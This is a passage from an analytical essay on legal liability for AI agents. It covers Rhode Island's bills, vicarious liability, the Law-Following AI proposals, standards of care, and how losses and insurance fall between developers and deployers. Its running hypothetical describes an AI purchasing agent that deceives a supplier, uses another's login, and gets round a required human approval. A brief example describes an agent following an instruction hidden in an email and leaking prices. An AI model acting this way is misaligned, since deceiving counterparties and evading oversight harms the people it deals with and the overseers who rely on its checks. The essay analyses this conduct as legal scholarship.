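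TechNet argued that liability regardless of the care a developer takes would remove the incentive to invest in safety. This seems wrong, because a developer that has to pay for its system's wrongful acts saves money by preventing them. TechNet also complained that injuries are hard to trace to a particular development decision. But under the bill, a claimant would have to trace the injury only to what the system did. In an ordinary negligence claim, the link to a development decision is often the hardest part.

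The opponents' arguments about control are better. TechNet warned that someone who releases a model for anyone to download could be liable for a use they knew nothing about. The Business Coalition said that deployers are often best placed to understand the risks of a particular use. Even one of the bill's supporters made a comparison that supports holding the deployer liable. Rose (2026), a member of Rhode Islanders for Personal Privacy, compared AI vendors with companies that have to answer for their employees' wrongs. But the deployer is more like the employer, who pays for an employee's wrong, and the developer is more like the college that trained the employee, which does not pay.

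None of the Rhode Island bills became law. A House committee held the first for further study in February 2025 (FastDemocracy, *HB 5224*, 2025), and a Senate committee did the same with the companion bill in March (BillTrack50, 2025). The 2026 bill was also held for further study, on March 26 (BillTrack50, *RI H8052*, 2026). *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI* (Castro, 2026) lists it among the bills that failed in that year's session.

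### Making the business that uses the system pay

Phillip Morgan would stay closer to the employer's rule. In *Tort Law and AI* he argues that tort law should be "tech-impartial", neither encouraging nor discouraging a new technology that creates the same level of risk as the old one. Victims should not lose rights because a business has changed how it works. Morgan therefore proposes a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI in commercial settings.

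This fits the supplier's complaint, since the wholesaler would have had to pay if a clerk had lied. It also limits the reform to the situation that justifies it. A grandparent who uses a chatbot to write a blog would be outside the rule because the chatbot has not replaced an employee.

In 2019, the independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies made a similar proposal to the European Commission. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies*, recommended that someone who uses autonomous technology in place of human helpers should be liable for it as they would be for those helpers. The group was concerned that a victim might otherwise receive less compensation than someone harmed by a human in an equivalent situation.

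The Expert Group would apply each country's existing vicarious liability rule, and these rules differ. A French employer is liable for an employee's wrong even if it supervised the employee well, while a German employer can often avoid liability under section 831 of the Civil Code by proving that it chose and supervised the employee with due care. A German wholesaler that had properly tested and monitored its AI purchasing agent might therefore avoid liability where a French one would have to pay. That is consistent with treating software like staff, but suppliers in the two countries would have different protection against the same agent.

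Under the Expert Group's approach, a court would at first mainly apply the standard it applies to human helpers. Once the technology outperforms them, the court would compare it with similar technology that was available and that the operator could be expected to use. Suppose competent radiologists miss ten tumours in every hundred, a hospital's system misses six, and a comparable system that the hospital could have bought misses two. The hospital could no longer defend a miss by saying that a competent radiologist might have made it too. Under Rhode Island's bill, the developer could still rely on the human standard, however good other systems had become.

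The answer would also depend on the operator's own duties. The Expert Group recommends that these include choosing the right system for the task, monitoring it and maintaining it. A small clinic would presumably not have to replace its system whenever a slightly better one appeared.

### Hypothetical duties or real ones

All these designs rely on a hypothetical human wrong. O'Keefe calls this the "Fictive Approach". Under it, "the AI system broke the law" is shorthand for "a human who did the same thing would have broken the law". O'Keefe prefers the "Actual Approach", under which the legislature would impose real duties on AI systems and the statement would be literally true.

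O'Keefe sees the appeal of the fiction, which requires no new kind of legal entity, matches the way people already talk, and resembles reasoning lawyers already use. For example, people can sensibly discuss whether the King of England acted lawfully, even though he may be immune from prosecution.

The Actual Approach comes from a larger project, Law-Following AI. O'Keefe et al. want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break important laws even when the people directing them order it. They especially want this in government, where officials' immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent. An agent can be law-following only if some law applies to it. O'Keefe et al. would therefore make AI agents "legal actors", meaning that the law would treat their acts as their own and impose duties on them without giving them rights.

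They argue that duties and rights can exist separately, because young children have many rights and few duties. They also respond to the objection that an AI system is only a tool. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, they say, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

One of O'Keefe's arguments for real duties is that they would provide the actual tort that respondeat superior requires. The Fictive Approach alone provides only a hypothetical one. O'Keefe concedes that lawmakers could extend the fiction to respondeat superior, but counts this as an extra change that real duties would make unnecessary.

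The extra change is small. A legislature could provide that, for the purposes of an employer's liability, an AI system commits a tort whenever a human would have committed one by doing the same thing. Statutes already base liability on hypothetical facts. Under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, for example, the US government must pay for many wrongs by its employees where it would be liable "if a private person".

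Giving an AI system real duties would not be enough to establish the supplier's claim either. Under the Restatement, a computer program still cannot be an agent, so a US court would have a tort but no employee who committed it. In England, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasoned that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable, and O'Keefe et al.'s legal actors would not be legal persons. Under either approach, a legislature would probably have to change the rule that makes employers liable.

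O'Keefe's argument has some force if courts have to manage without such a change. An AI purchasing agent that had a real duty of honesty but could not be sued would be much like Mr Broom, who had wronged his wife but was immune from her claim, and whose employer still had to pay. Real duties would therefore let judges extend a familiar line of cases, whereas a legal fiction applies only as far as the statute that creates it.

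O'Keefe considers a different argument the strongest. Future agents may copy themselves, delegate work to the copies, erase their own memories and reason in forms that people cannot read. Judges would then have to ask whether a human would have broken the law by doing something that no human can do. This is TechNet's objection in another form, and it is a serious one for a statute meant to last. But giving AI systems real duties would solve only part of the problem. If an AI system had a duty to take reasonable care, a court would still have to decide what that meant for a system with 500 copies. The advantage of the Actual Approach is that the court could answer without referring to a human.

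O'Keefe also points out that the fiction cannot work for rules written only for AI, since a human could not break them. Lawmakers can, however, impose such rules on companies. Castro reports that Rhode Island passed a law in 2026 requiring the platforms behind AI companions to remind users regularly that they are not communicating with a human. Because this duty falls on the platforms, the state did not need to create a new kind of legal actor.

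More than forty scholars discussed these ideas at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that some worried that giving AI systems duties would draw attention away from their developers. Others doubted that duties could work without any rights. To decide fairly whether a system had broken the law, a court might have to allow it a lawyer, an appeal and some defenses. The *Proceedings* accepts this criticism but suggests that an AI system could have far fewer rights than most legal persons. Putting the purchasing agent on trial would add expense and delay for a supplier that wants its money back.

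### Making the AI system a legal person

Full legal personality would give an AI system rights as well as duties, and the system itself could be sued. Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises "radical" option of granting AI legal personality* summarizes the reasons for and against in the Law Commission's discussion paper. Personality could fill gaps in liability. It might also encourage innovation by separating developers from their systems' liabilities, and give the systems a reason to avoid liability. But developers could use their systems to shield themselves from liability, and suing a system would be worthwhile only if it had its own money.

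The arguments about innovation and shields concern the same effect. If a developer no longer has to pay for what its system does, it will take more risks, and the people the system harms will bear some of the losses. Shareholders already have this kind of protection, since they normally lose only what they invested. But a company needs people to run it, and they can be personally liable for their own torts, whereas an AI system has nobody inside it who could be sued in the same way.

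Whether an AI system would try to avoid liability depends on how its developer trained it. A system might well protect its funds if training had given it a goal that required them, but a developer can train a system to avoid harm without giving it any funds.

Giving AI systems legal personality would also require lawmakers to decide which systems qualify, perhaps by their autonomy, awareness or capacity for intention. They would need a way to identify each system, and would have to decide whether it must have an owner and whether to limit the owner's liability. The Commission adds that a court would still have to choose a standard of care, and asks whether a reasonable professional is the right comparison for a system that is better than people at some things and worse at others.

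The Expert Group concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality for liability purposes, because existing people and organizations can answer for the harm. That still seems right, since a person or organization has to provide the money whether or not the system has legal personality, and a rule of imputed fault identifies who must pay.

### The supplier's claim under the Rhode Island bill

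If the 2026 bill had become law and applied to the supplier's loss, the supplier still could not have used it against the wholesaler. Only developers would be liable under the bill, and the wholesaler licensed its model without training or fine-tuning one. The bill would therefore not have added to the wholesaler's liability, even though the wholesaler would have paid for the clerk's lie.

The early steps of the claim against the model's developer look strong. A clerk who knowingly made the same false statement would have committed deceit. The agent's log shows that it had the true facts, so a jury would probably conclude that a person in those circumstances would have known the statement was false. Under the presumption, the court would then treat the agent as having known this too, and the developer would have trouble rebutting it.

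It is less certain that the supplier's $200,000 loss counts as an injury. The bill covers "all injuries" without defining the word, and its official explanation refers to injured "individuals", which a company is not. The supplier could reply that deceit usually causes financial loss, so a rule that covers any intentional tort must cover that loss too. Representative Lauren Carson also cited the use of AI in financial systems as a reason for the 2025 bill.

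The bigger problem is that the wholesaler carelessly left the agent unsupervised. If that negligence caused the lie, the developer owes nothing under the bill, and the supplier has to sue the wholesaler under existing law.

In the case of the misused login, the supplier might have no claim against anyone. A business can be careless without owing anyone a duty to prevent purely financial loss. If "negligence" in the bill means only carelessness, the wholesaler's carelessness would excuse the developer even though the wholesaler is not liable for the loss. A drafter could prevent this by excusing the developer only when the user is liable to the claimant.

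The result changes if the wholesaler was careful. Suppose it required its finance manager to approve every email, and the agent avoided this check by typing the false statement into the supplier's website. If the wholesaler had no reason to expect this, and the loss counts as an injury, the developer would have to pay the $200,000. Neither defense would help the developer, because an honest clerk would not have lied and a lie is not a capabilities failure. The rival buyers might also have a claim, since a human who deliberately cancelled their orders could be liable for interfering with their contracts.

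If the agent had instead misread a spreadsheet and sent the wrong figure, there would be no deceit. The supplier would have to show that a clerk who made the same error would have been negligent and owed the supplier a duty of care, which is difficult when the only loss is financial. And if a careful clerk could have made the error, the 2026 defenses would also protect the developer from a claim that it had tested the model badly.

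Under Morgan's proposal, the supplier could recover from the wholesaler for the original lie. Under the Expert Group's, it could do so wherever an employer would be liable for a clerk. The supplier would not have to prove that anyone at the wholesaler was careless. Whether the developer had been careful would matter only if the wholesaler could not pay.

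## Choosing the standard, the payer and the price

A rule that made the wholesaler pay for its purchasing agent's lie, as it would for a clerk's, would compensate the supplier and affect whether the wholesaler uses software or clerks in future. If businesses pay too little for the harm their AI systems cause, some will replace careful employees with worse systems. If they pay too much, some will keep employees who do more harm than the systems would.

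### Three rules for one invented firm

The figures in this example are invented. A firm's clerks cause outsiders 14 losses a year of $50,000 each, or $700,000 in total. Under the ordinary rule of employer liability, the firm pays $500,000 for the ten losses that result from a clerk's negligence, and the victims of the other four get nothing.

The firm could replace the clerks with an AI system that would cause eight losses totaling $400,000. Five of the eight would result from conduct that would be negligent in a human. Two of those five would also result from the firm's own negligence, such as giving the system access it did not need. In this example, the firm is the only possible defendant, and every victim with a good claim recovers the full loss.

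| Rule for the AI system | Liability with the AI system | Liability saved by replacing the clerks | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $100,000 | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Imputed fault | $250,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Strict liability | $400,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

The switch avoids $300,000 of harm a year, so it is worth making if the AI system costs up to $300,000 a year more than the clerks. Under negligence, the firm would pay up to $400,000 more, which exceeds the harm avoided, so the rule leads to over-adoption. Under imputed fault, the firm would turn down a system that cost $275,000 more, and under strict liability it would turn down one that cost $150,000 more. Both rules lead to under-adoption, and strict liability causes more of it.

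The differences come from harm that the firm does not pay for. The clerks' victims bear $200,000 of uncompensated loss. Under negligence, the AI system's victims bear $300,000, even though the system does far less harm in total. The firm's saving exceeds the harm avoided by that extra $100,000.

Strict liability discourages the safer system only because the clerks remain under a more lenient rule. If the firm also had to pay for all 14 of the clerks' losses, switching would save it $300,000. But that would be a much larger reform, because employers would then have to pay for blameless accidents, such as a crash caused by a delivery driver's unforeseeable heart attack.

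Now suppose the AI system is less safe than the clerks. It causes 18 losses, or $900,000 of harm, 13 of them through conduct that would be negligent in a human. Only two still result from the firm's own negligence. Replacing the clerks adds $200,000 of harm, but under negligence the firm still saves $400,000 in liability. Under imputed fault its liability rises by $150,000, which is $50,000 less than the added harm. Under strict liability it rises by $400,000, which is $200,000 more than the added harm but at least discourages the switch.

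A court could improve the result under negligence by finding that the firm was careless to choose such a bad system. Each victim would then have to prove that the clerks would have avoided that particular loss.

Imputed fault comes closest in both versions, but partly because of the numbers used in the example. It would do much worse if most of the AI system's losses were ones a careful human might also have caused. The example also leaves out benefits to outsiders, which Herbosch considers one of the few features that make AI liability distinctive. An agent that detects forged invoices, for example, may protect suppliers who pay nothing for it. A firm that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit may use such a system too little.

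### Whether the law should be neutral

Morgan's principle of neutrality, from *Tort Law and AI*, is that the law should not favor one of two equally risky technologies over the other. Suppose the AI system causes the same 14 losses as the clerks, and ten would again count as negligent if a human had caused them. Imputed fault is neutral because the firm pays $500,000 whether it uses the clerks or the AI system. If the firm switches to the AI system, it saves $400,000 under negligence and pays $200,000 more under strict liability, although the risk is unchanged.

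The principle doesn't cover cases where the risks differ, as they usually will. A natural extension is that the switch should change a firm's liability by as much as it changes the harm. None of the three rules does this exactly in the invented example, because each leaves a different share of the harm with the victims.

The law can also depart from neutrality in the victims' favour. Lim and Morgan, in *Private Law and Artificial Intelligence*, summarize James Goudkamp's criticism of the British statute on self-driving cars. A pedestrian hit by a human driver must prove negligence, unlike one hit by a self-driving car. Luck determines which rule applies, and Goudkamp finds no sign that Parliament considered whether this preference was appropriate.

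*Just Strict Liability* rejects the idea behind neutrality. It argues that giving work that calls for human care to a machine that cannot care is itself a wrong, even if the machine is efficient and low-risk, because doing so treats the people affected as unworthy of real care. A nursing home resident could plausibly make this complaint, but it is weak coming from a supplier, who probably never expected personal concern from the wholesaler's clerk and mainly wants accurate credit figures.

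Ryan Abbott, a law professor, objects to neutrality for a different reason. He wants the law to encourage automation that prevents accidents. *The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott 2018) starts from the premise that people pay for accidents only when they are negligent, while the suppliers of machines are strictly liable. The same injury therefore creates more liability when a machine causes it, and businesses may keep using people even where machines would be safer.

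Abbott and Morgan seem to disagree about current law mostly because they are thinking of different losses. Abbott's main example is a car that injures someone, where product liability may apply. Morgan, who thinks current law leaves victims of AI with too little, is concerned with AI systems that replace employees. Morgan's description is more accurate for the purchasing agent, because product liability does not normally cover a purely financial loss.

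### A reasonable human or a reasonable computer

Abbott would change the rule in stages. Once a supplier proved that its system was safer on average than a person doing the same task, the supplier would be liable only if the system's act was negligent. Although this test is called negligence, it is a form of imputed fault, because the court would look at what the system did and not at how carefully anyone had designed it.

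The supplier would have to keep proving its case. If Tesla predicted one death for every 200 million miles of self-driving, but claimants showed one for every 50 million, Abbott would return the company to strict liability. This gives suppliers a strong reason to improve an unsafe system, but it also creates a jump in liability. In the invented firm, a system that caused 13 losses, nine of them negligent by human standards, would cost its supplier $450,000. One that caused 15 would be less safe than the clerks and would cost $750,000. The supplier would owe $300,000 more for only $100,000 more harm, so the parties would have good reason to dispute the safety statistics.

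In the next stage, Abbott would judge people by what a computer would have done. Suppose a child runs into the road 150 feet ahead of a car travelling at 40 miles an hour, and the human driver cannot stop in time. If a self-driving car would have stopped in about 100 feet, the driver would be liable, even if they reacted well by human standards. Abbott compares this with existing law, which holds clumsy people to the standard of an average person.

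The computer standard would apply only where automation was practicable. A driver would not have to match a system that did not exist, was unavailable, cost too much or was not allowed by regulations.

Abbott rejects a simpler test, which asks whether a reasonable person would have let the computer drive. Suppose self-driving cars are ten times safer than people overall but only half as safe on ice. A careful driver skids on black ice and hits someone. Under the simpler test, she may be liable for having driven at all, though she was safer than the computer in those conditions. Under Abbott's test, she is not liable if the computer would have crashed too.

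Once computers set the standard for people, they would also set it for each other, so a court could compare a self-driving Audi's stopping distance with a Volvo's. Abbott suggests using the customary, average or safest technology as the standard, but these choices have very different effects. If the safest system sets the standard, every other supplier pays for any accident that system would have avoided, which is close to strict liability for most of the market. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns of a related problem, that large developers such as OpenAI and Google might avoid building specialized agents if those agents are held to a higher standard.

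The choice between a human and a computer standard matters most for errors that only a human or only a computer would make. For example, an agent might mistake a sentence in a customer's email for an instruction and send a supplier's confidential prices to the supplier's rivals. No careful clerk would do that, so the conduct fails the human standard. If every comparable agent would have made the same mistake, the conduct could pass the computer standard, and the supplier would bear the loss from an industry-wide weakness.

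An agent might overlook a clause in a 900-page contract that a careful clerk might also have missed but any comparable agent would have found. The agent would meet the human standard but fail the computer standard. The Rhode Island defenses would protect its developer because they rely on the human standard alone. A drafter could instead require an AI system to meet both standards, rather than moving from one to the other as the 2019 EU proposal would. Requiring both would protect victims better but would also require paying more experts.

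Strict liability avoids the comparison. Yao thinks it serves victims better where evidence of how the human and the AI system interacted cannot be obtained. Applying it when a company has kept no logs would also give companies a reason to keep them. Strict liability works better for physical injuries than for financial losses. For financial losses, a drafter would need at least a list of prohibited conduct, such as making false statements or using someone else's login, to distinguish losses caused by lies from those caused by competition.

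### Care, and how much to use a system

Economists separate how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Suppose an agent's credit statements cost outsiders an average of $2 each, even after every worthwhile check. Under negligence law the firm does not pay for those losses, so it will send a statement worth only $1 to it. Under strict liability the firm would expect to pay $2 for sending that statement, so it would not send it.

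*Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) tries to get both choices right for the operator, the victim and the manufacturer. Under its rule, the operator pays if only the operator was careless, and the victim bears the loss if only the victim was. If both took care, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot was not defective. If both were careless, the loss falls on one or both of them, depending on the version of the rule.

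In their model, the expected loss is:

(*w* × *z* ÷ *r*) × *p* × *L*

Here *w* is how much the operator uses the robot, *z* is how active the victim is, *r* is what the manufacturer spends on research, *p* reflects the chance of an accident given everyone's care, and *L* is the size of the loss. Doubling research spending halves the expected loss. If $10 million of research leaves $40 million of expected losses, then $20 million leaves $20 million and $40 million leaves $10 million. The total cost is lowest at $20 million of research, and a manufacturer that must pay for the losses will choose that amount.

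The remaining problem is overuse. Operators who take care expect to pay nothing for accidents, so they use the robot too much. Guerra and colleagues would solve this with a per-use fee that reflects the manufacturer's expected liability. AI developers could do something similar, since many already charge by the amount of text a model processes. But a credit statement and a birthday poem may use the same amount of text, so a fee based on volume alone would not reflect the difference in risk.

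The model assumes that a human operator has some control over the robot and that courts can tell whether the operator took the right amount of care. It does not cover fully autonomous robots. Its liability rules also do not stop victims from exposing themselves to too much risk when they have no dealings with the operator or manufacturer.

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Steven Shavell, a Harvard economist of law, reaches a less encouraging result for a world in which every car drives itself. He considers a collision that costs A and B $25,000 each. With no liability, each bears their own loss. If each must instead compensate the other, each pays $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each is still $25,000 worse off. Either way, neither person has to consider more than half of the $50,000 cost to society when deciding how far to travel or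 how safe a car to buy.

Making manufacturers strictly liable does not help, because they pass on to each customer only the $25,000 loss that the customer's car caused the other person. Shavell would have injurers or manufacturers pay damages to the state, so that each traveller would bear their own loss and also pay for the other person's. But Guerra and colleagues point out that victims who receive no damages have little reason to sue.

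The result depends on both sides creating the same kind of risk, since Shavell assumes that every accident involves two autonomous vehicles with equal losses. The result would be relevant to a market where the wholesaler and the supplier both used AI agents that harmed each other about equally often. It is much less relevant to the supplier's case, where one agent lied and only one company lost money.

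### Developer or deployer

The wholesaler decides what the purchasing agent is for, which accounts it can use and whether anyone reviews its emails. The developer decides how the model behaves when it cannot reach its goal honestly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would place liability for a failure on whoever controls the part of the system that failed. Under that rule, a deployer would not be responsible for parts it cannot control just because it was named as the system's owner.

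The two companies also know different things. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains, users know best how they will use a system, but may not know about weaknesses discovered earlier in the supply chain. Buiten (2024), in *Product liability for defective AI*, would define defects partly by how much control and awareness of risk the producer and the user each have. This is sensible between the two companies, but it can draw the victim into their dispute. Here the victim is the supplier, who may have no idea which company could have prevented the lie.

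Economists often favour placing liability on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that when several companies in a long supply chain can each reduce the harm, any company that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it. A rule that exempts the wholesaler or the developer therefore needs some other way to influence that company's decisions.

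A user's liability may influence the developer through the price of the AI system. A hospital that has to pay for a diagnostic tool's errors should be willing to pay more for an accurate tool, so the developer has a reason to build one. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find that making the user fully liable is best if users judge the tool's accuracy correctly. If users overrate it, they may check too little and the developer can profit from their mistake, so sharing liability with the developer can be better. Their model assumes that both parties can pay damages and that a human makes the final decision.

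De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that users cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy. The price then gives the developer too little reason to invest, so liability has to provide that reason. Making users liable is worthwhile only if it leads them to check the AI system's answers. Once the system is accurate enough that users stop checking, liability should move to the developer. A legislature might therefore have to change who pays as AI systems improve.

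These models reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different things about what buyers know. A wholesaler choosing a purchasing agent is probably closer to the users in De Chiara and colleagues' model, since it can read the developer's test results but cannot see how the agent behaves in situations nobody tested. The wholesaler should still bear some liability, because it can add a check before the agent sends a credit statement.

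Prices also work badly when one developer serves many deployers. Suppose a safety improvement costs the developer $8 million and saves ten deployers $1 million each. The improvement is worth making, but the developer will lose $3 million if it can recover only half of the savings through its fees. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that developers may underinvest for this reason. The model covers fairly minor errors, not catastrophes, and assumes that only the deployers pay for accidents.

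Tsoy also finds a similar result when the developer is liable, which suggests that moving liability to the developer may not be enough to solve the problem. Minimum safety requirements do increase investment in the model, but strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

For business agents such as the wholesaler's, it seems better for the deployer to pay first. The victim can usually identify the deployer, and the deployer chose to let software do the work. But the developer should also be liable to the victim when its model's wrongful behaviour contributed to the loss. The argument for making the developer pay first is stronger for the most capable models, because Weil's concern about risks that remain despite reasonable care is more relevant to them.

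### Dividing the loss

If both companies are liable for the same loss, the law must set how much the supplier can collect from each. Suppose a court finds the wholesaler 75% responsible for the supplier's $200,000 loss and the developer 25%. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the full amount from either company. If the wholesaler pays it all, it can recover $50,000 from the developer through a claim called contribution. Under several liability, the supplier can collect only $150,000 from the wholesaler and $50,000 from the developer.

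The difference matters when the wholesaler has no money. Under joint and several liability, the developer pays the supplier $200,000 and is left with a worthless $150,000 claim against the wholesaler. Under several liability, the supplier gets only $50,000. England generally uses joint and several liability. US states vary, and some apply it only to a defendant whose share of the fault reaches a threshold such as 51%.

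A rule that made only deployers liable could accidentally stop them from claiming contribution, a share of the damages, from developers. An English wholesaler, like a hospital with a faulty diagnostic tool, could not claim contribution from a careful developer that was not itself liable. Large companies can negotiate over who bears the loss, but a small wholesaler may have to accept the developer's standard terms. A legislature could give deployers a right to contribution that those terms cannot remove.

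Juries may also shift some of the loss to the victim. In an experiment reported in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Of these participants, 36% gave the AI system some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked participants to divide the fault again. Some of the AI system's share moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI system, depending on the method of calculation.

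This can be expensive for victims, because in most states a victim who is 10% at fault loses 10% of the damages, and in a few a victim who is at fault at all can lose all of them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for companies and people who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. That would protect a victim when jurors shift blame to a user who cannot pay, but not when they shift it to the victim. A judge could perhaps reduce both problems by telling jurors from the start whom they may blame. The participants read short descriptions online and did not deliberate, so a real jury might behave differently.

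### Companies that cannot pay

A company with few assets can ignore part of the harm it causes. Suppose a safety check costing $100 would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $200,000 loss, which is an expected loss of $200. A company with only $50,000 can lose no more than that, so its own expected cost is $50 and it will skip the check. Strict liability does not solve this problem, because the company still cannot pay more than it has.

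One solution is to make the developer pay whatever the deployer cannot. As De Chiara and colleagues explain, the economists Hay and Spier showed in 2005 that this can be desirable for ordinary products when the users who cause harm cannot pay. The developer would then have a reason to charge uninsured customers more or refuse to give them powerful agents. Either would be difficult for a developer that lets anyone download its model, since it may not know who its customers are.

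Insurance is the other solution. In England, the Third Parties (Rights against Insurers) Act 2010 lets a victim claim directly from an insolvent defendant's insurer, without sharing the money with other creditors. But the insurer owes only what the policy covers, and insurers have begun to exclude AI.

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies covering company directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans (Carrier Management, 2026). In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many US insurers use, released optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. The definition of generative AI quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers any trained system with the "ability to create content or responses", which would include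 almost every AI agent.

One of the Verisk forms excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which normally includes defamation. A lawyer reports in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators to let them use these forms. Some insurers may instead cover AI for an extra premium, according to Carrier Management. Jones Day (2026) points out that other policies may still apply, such as cyber or property insurance, which might cover a company's own losses when an AI failure interrupts its business.

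Insurers could have adopted these exclusions even if AI systems are no more dangerous than employees, because they have little experience of pricing AI risks and the losses may arrive together. Careless clerks at 1,000 firms will make different mistakes at different times, but if those firms all use the same model, one faulty update could cause the same loss at all of them in a week. An insurer might refuse that risk even if the average loss were low.

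When insurers do cover AI systems, premiums can give deployers some of the same incentives as a liability rule. Deployers have a reason to make agents get approval before contacting outsiders if this lowers their premiums, but much less reason if the insurer charges every firm the same. Where no cover is available, a cautious firm may keep its clerks even though an AI system would be safer, while a firm with no assets to lose may use the system anyway. A legislature could require deployers to insure, as Britain does for drivers, but if insurers refused to offer cover, the requirement would effectively ban deployment.

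The Verisk exclusions may make little difference to the supplier, because a general liability policy would not normally cover a bad debt caused by a false credit statement. A policy for professional errors might cover such a debt, if it covered the wholesaler's purchasing at all, but Berkley's exclusion is aimed at that kind of policy.

A developer could fill some of the gap by promising to pay its customers' liabilities. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers sued for copyright infringement over material its AI software generates. They suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the developer to investing more in avoiding infringement. A similar promise for agents would help the supplier most if the supplier could enforce it directly. Otherwise, if the wholesaler became insolvent, the developer's payment could go to the wholesaler's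 creditors as a group.
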